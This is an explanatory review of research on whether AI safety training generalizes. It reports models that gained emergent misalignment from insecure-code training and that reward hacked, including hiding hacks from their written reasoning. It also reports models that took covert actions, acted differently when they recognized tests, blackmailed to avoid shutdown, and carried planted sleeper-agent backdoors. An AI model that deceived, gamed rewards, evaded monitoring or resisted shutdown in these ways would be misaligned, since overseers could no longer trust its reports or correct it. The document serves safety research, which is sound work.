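Safety training can fail in real use even if a model never suspects that it is being tested. The model may have learned to behave well only in the kinds of situation it practiced, such as conversations, and not in others, such as long tasks with software tools. One way to express how far the training carries over is

carry-over = (relative reduction in misbehavior far from the training scenarios) / (relative reduction close to them)

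If training removes 90 percent of misbehavior in tests that resemble the training scenarios and 45 percent in tests that don't, the carry-over is 0.5.

### How learned exploits spread

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can also make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which models learned to write insecure code without telling the user. The same models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

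Reward hacking can spread in the same way. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment with the kind of reinforcement learning that the company uses for its products. Models that learned to reward hack during this training also misbehaved in other tests. The researchers then gave these models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misbehavior fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The carry-over was therefore only about 0.3 on the worst of these tests, and a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

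MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that training a model to cheat can lead to other bad behavior because of associations the model formed while learning from ordinary text. If cheating usually appears alongside other bad behavior in that text, strengthening one may also strengthen the other. This fits Anthropic's simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which ordinary Claude models did not attack the company but a version trained to reward hack often did.

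### Inoculation prompting

If the association causes the spread, developers might be able to break it without removing every flaw from their training environments. In inoculation prompting, they state in the training prompt that the exploit is allowed. The model still exploits the flaw and earns the reward, but it is following instructions, so the training no longer links the exploit to disobedience or deceit. Developers leave the statement out when people use the model.

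This method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. It is meant to keep the exploit from affecting the model's other behavior, not to stop the model from learning the exploit.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The model behaved well in standard tests without that instruction, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as one telling it to be as truth-seeking as possible. The same harmless instructions caused no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

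Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life with 3,000 harmless examples. A model trained on this data called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked its name in the same format as the 90 answers. The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction, or inoculation prompt: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time, but with it the rate was close to 100 percent. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back in many cases, so the models had apparently tied the behavior partly to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar instructions undid its effect.

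Dubiński and colleagues call such behavior conditional misalignment, because it appears only when a prompt contains a cue from training. They also found it after other repairs. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the same set of questions, with and without a cue. In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. In the last two, it was a note that the user was preparing a class.

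| Training | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% |
| The same requests | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

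Training on harmless data after the insecure code nearly solved the problem, while mixing the two kinds of data mostly hid it. If a developer tested the GPT-4o model from the first row and one question in a hundred asked for a Python string, the overall rate of misaligned answers would be at most about 0.6 percent, which the developer could easily mistake for occasional errors.

These experiments were small and used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Anthropic's models instead learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test repeated the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time after learning from another model's answers and 11.6 percent after learning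 from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4 percent to 3.1 percent when the training examples included written reasoning. Much of that drop has another cause, because the rate fell to 6.3 percent even when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same examples.

Inoculation prompting may therefore work better in Anthropic's training than in these experiments, but the study's researchers didn't test it under full reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results also depend on the procedure. When they rewrote finished attempts to include the permission and trained models on the rewritten attempts, the models still misbehaved, especially on agentic tasks.

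Later work has tried to predict which prompts will act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the network's internal activity just before it answered different prompts. Prompts that produced activity more like the inoculation prompt's brought back more of the suppressed behavior, and this similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than text similarity did. Developers know their own inoculation prompts, so they could use this comparison to search for dangerous instructions before releasing a model.

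*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training and marked the bad examples not with an English phrase but with an invented word, which should be unlikely to appear by accident in real use. But every cue the researchers tested raised misalignment. Prompts that negated the inoculation or replaced the invented word with English synonyms often raised it too, although the effect varied widely between training runs.

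None of these follow-up experiments used reward hacking as the bad behavior. If opposite instructions also act as triggers in models trained with reward hacking, a warning not to exploit the tests could make an inoculated model more likely to misbehave, because the warning resembles the permission given in training.

### Training against covert actions

Safety training can also target misbehavior directly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint experiment with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. Under these principles, the model must not take covert actions or strategically deceive, must report violations, and must refuse and alert someone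 if it can't comply.

The training targeted a single type of covert behavior. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments that different researchers had built for different uses. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

The improvement was smaller in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where the training reduced deception, such as claiming to have fixed code that still didn't work, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. That is a relative reduction of about 55 percent, compared with about 97 percent in the staged tests. If the staged tests count as closer to the training, the carry-over is a little under 0.6, though this figure is rough because OpenAI measured deception differently in the two settings.

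One possible reason for the difference is that the models got better at recognizing the staged tests. After training, the share of cases in which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, and o4-mini's share rose from 0.9 to 5.5 percent. Adding thoughts about being tested to the models' written reasoning reduced covert actions, and removing such thoughts increased them.

If each new case of stated awareness prevented one covert action, the increase in stated awareness would account for 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3 improved, or about a sixth, but for more than half of o4-mini's improvement. The models may also have recognized tests without saying so, which could account for more. But Apollo Research found that models often guessed wrongly what a test was for and which behavior it checked for, so recognizing a test doesn't guarantee a good result.

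This was also a fairly easy case because nobody had instructed or trained the models to resist the safety training, as the speaker points out in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that such training may only teach a model to hide its scheming.

### Examples, reasons and advice

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, trace this behavior in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. To compare several kinds of safety training, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged dilemmas, where it could blackmail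 someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Examples used in training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model does nothing wrong | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
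| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

To get the explanations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The model already avoided the wrong action in the plain examples, so the difference between 15 and 3 percent comes from the explanations.

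The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about staged dilemmas. The effect of the advice training also carried over further. In a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on staged dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior.

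The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on staged dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with Sonnet 4. Training close to a test also meant that the test no longer gave warning of the wider problem, which the training had not fixed.

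In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, misbehavior was 19 percent, barely lower than with no extra training. The quality of the reasons therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of situation.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The training may have helped because a model relies on the text about AI it was trained on when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one of the scenarios, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

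Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this effect of background reading more directly. They trained models on documents about the intended rules of behavior before training them on the usual examples. Two models trained on identical examples could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they saw first, so the examples alone evidently don't determine what a model learns from them.

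Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. In a later assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's judgment rather than the result of one experiment. It is compatible with the success of the advice examples, since a few methods can carry over well even if most attempts don't.

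### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Safety training can also change what a model writes about its behavior more than the behavior itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which words related to reward hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

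Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126. The number that the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the model's reasoning to count hacks would have seen a small decrease, even though the total had risen.

In a comparison run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

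This problem may get worse as models become more capable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The trend isn't uniform, though. According to Cheng, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. To tell whether a model behaves well for the intended reasons, researchers will have to rely more on its actions and internal activity.

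### Carry-over and capability

The best-known result on model size comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behavior survived supervised training, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it. It was most persistent in the largest models, which is a reason to worry about capability. However, *Sleeper Agents* tested whether safety training could remove planted behavior, not how far good behavior carries over to other situations, and its models are now several generations old.

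Dubiński and colleagues' results give a weaker hint in the same direction. After the same training, GPT-4.1, the newer model, showed more conditional misalignment than GPT-4o, at 31.2 percent versus 22.3 percent for the mixture and 7.1 percent versus 0.3 percent for the teaching requests. A more capable model might learn more precisely which cues go with which behavior. But two models from one company can't establish this, and another comparison in the same study suggests the opposite. Training a model on its own answers greatly reduced conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and adding written reasoning to the examples also helped the larger model more.

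OpenAI's training against covert actions removed about 97 percent of them in each of its two models. The models were close in ability, and how well the training carried over to each can't be compared because OpenAI reports only one pair of figures for deception in ordinary conversations. OpenAI nevertheless expects more capable models to recognize tests more often if training methods stay the same.

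Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. The company has used the methods on every released model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements and no sign so far that the methods weaken as models become more capable. But the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about this. Anthropic changed many other parts of its training over the same period, so the improvement from one release to the next isn't evidence of how well any single method worked.

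Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, varied model size in a controlled way, although they trained on faulty rewards rather than safety scenarios. They turned a set of small grid puzzles into text and trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of them. The models train on each puzzle's visible reward, and two of the puzzles also have a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

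In one puzzle, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The model loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts every crossing. Before training, all the models did badly on both measures. Afterward, the two smaller models had hidden scores near zero. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the largest model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model therefore did more of what the designers wanted, but a gap of roughly 15 points remained. (The researchers stopped its training early because of the cost.)

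In a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing arrows in the right direction, models of every size learned to step back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, whereas completing laps would have scored about 50. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models were already good enough to find the nearest reward immediately, so they never tried the longer route. In the puzzle with the supervisor, encouraging the models to explore only delayed this behavior.

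A separate test, which involved no training, suggests another way capability could matter. One puzzle contains a square that may switch the agent off, and a safe agent should not avoid that square. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. It walked in, was switched off, and concluded that it had picked up the object. A more capable model might understand the square and go around it, so good behavior that depends on a misunderstanding could disappear as models improve, even if the safety training stays the same.

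None of these experiments directly tests whether carry-over weakens with capability. A direct test would give several models from one family the same safety training until they all did equally well in tests resembling the training, and then compare them in distant situations. For example, if a small and a large model both misbehaved 20 percent of the time everywhere before training, and training removed 95 percent of that misbehavior in the nearby tests, both would then misbehave in 1 percent of those tests. If carry-over were 0.9 for the small model and 0.4 for the large one, they would misbehave in about 3 percent and 12 percent of distant situations, respectively. Researchers would also have to check that the large model wasn't better at recognizing the distant situations as tests, which would make its carry-over look higher than it is.

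### Varied scenarios as domain randomization

Kutasov and colleagues also tried something close to domain randomization. Their basic safety scenarios covered many topics, but nearly all were conversations in which the user made a harmful request, with few or no other instructions. They kept the requests and added descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied instructions. Some of the instructions described a situation in which helping was supposedly acceptable.

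Adding safety scenarios with unused tools to the training mix produced a small but significant improvement in how quickly the model learned to behave well in the staged dilemmas, where it does act through tools. The unused tools resemble the irrelevant objects that Tobin and colleagues scattered through their simulated images. Neither changes the right answer, so training discourages the system from treating them as important. If every safety scenario lacks tools, a model can learn to be careful only when there are no tools.

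As in robotics, varying the training scenarios can't remove a feature that they all share. For example, every safety scenario may include an obvious temptation, however much the tools and topics vary. The range of variation is also harder to choose than in robotics, where designers can measure friction and mass and choose a range around the results, because nobody can measure the range of situations that a general-purpose model will face.

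Like a robot policy with memory, a language model can behave differently in different versions of its environment, which weakens the protection that varied training gives. It doesn't have to test its surroundings first, because the prompt often reveals the situation. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with mixed training data, reducing the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 percent cut GPT-4o's misaligned answers only from 25.0 to 22.3 percent when the prompt resembled the code. When it didn't, even the model trained on 90 percent insecure code behaved well. The harmless examples mainly taught the model how to behave in ordinary conversations. More capable models may pick up fainter cues, in which case developers would need more varied scenarios to get the same protection.

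Variety may also matter less than what the model learns from each scenario. The training against covert actions used one type of misbehavior and still produced large improvements in 26 different evaluations, perhaps because the model learned to apply written principles. Training on three million tokens of advice had a larger effect than training on 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas. Domain randomization has no equivalent, because a robot policy learns only from its reward and can't read an explanation of why a movement is wrong.

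Researchers could check how far the comparison with robotics holds by training models of several sizes on one, ten and a hundred kinds of safety scenario, with the same total number of examples, and testing them all on kinds that none had trained on. Kutasov and colleagues varied the scenarios but used one model, while Çağatan and Zhao varied the size of the model but used the same puzzles.
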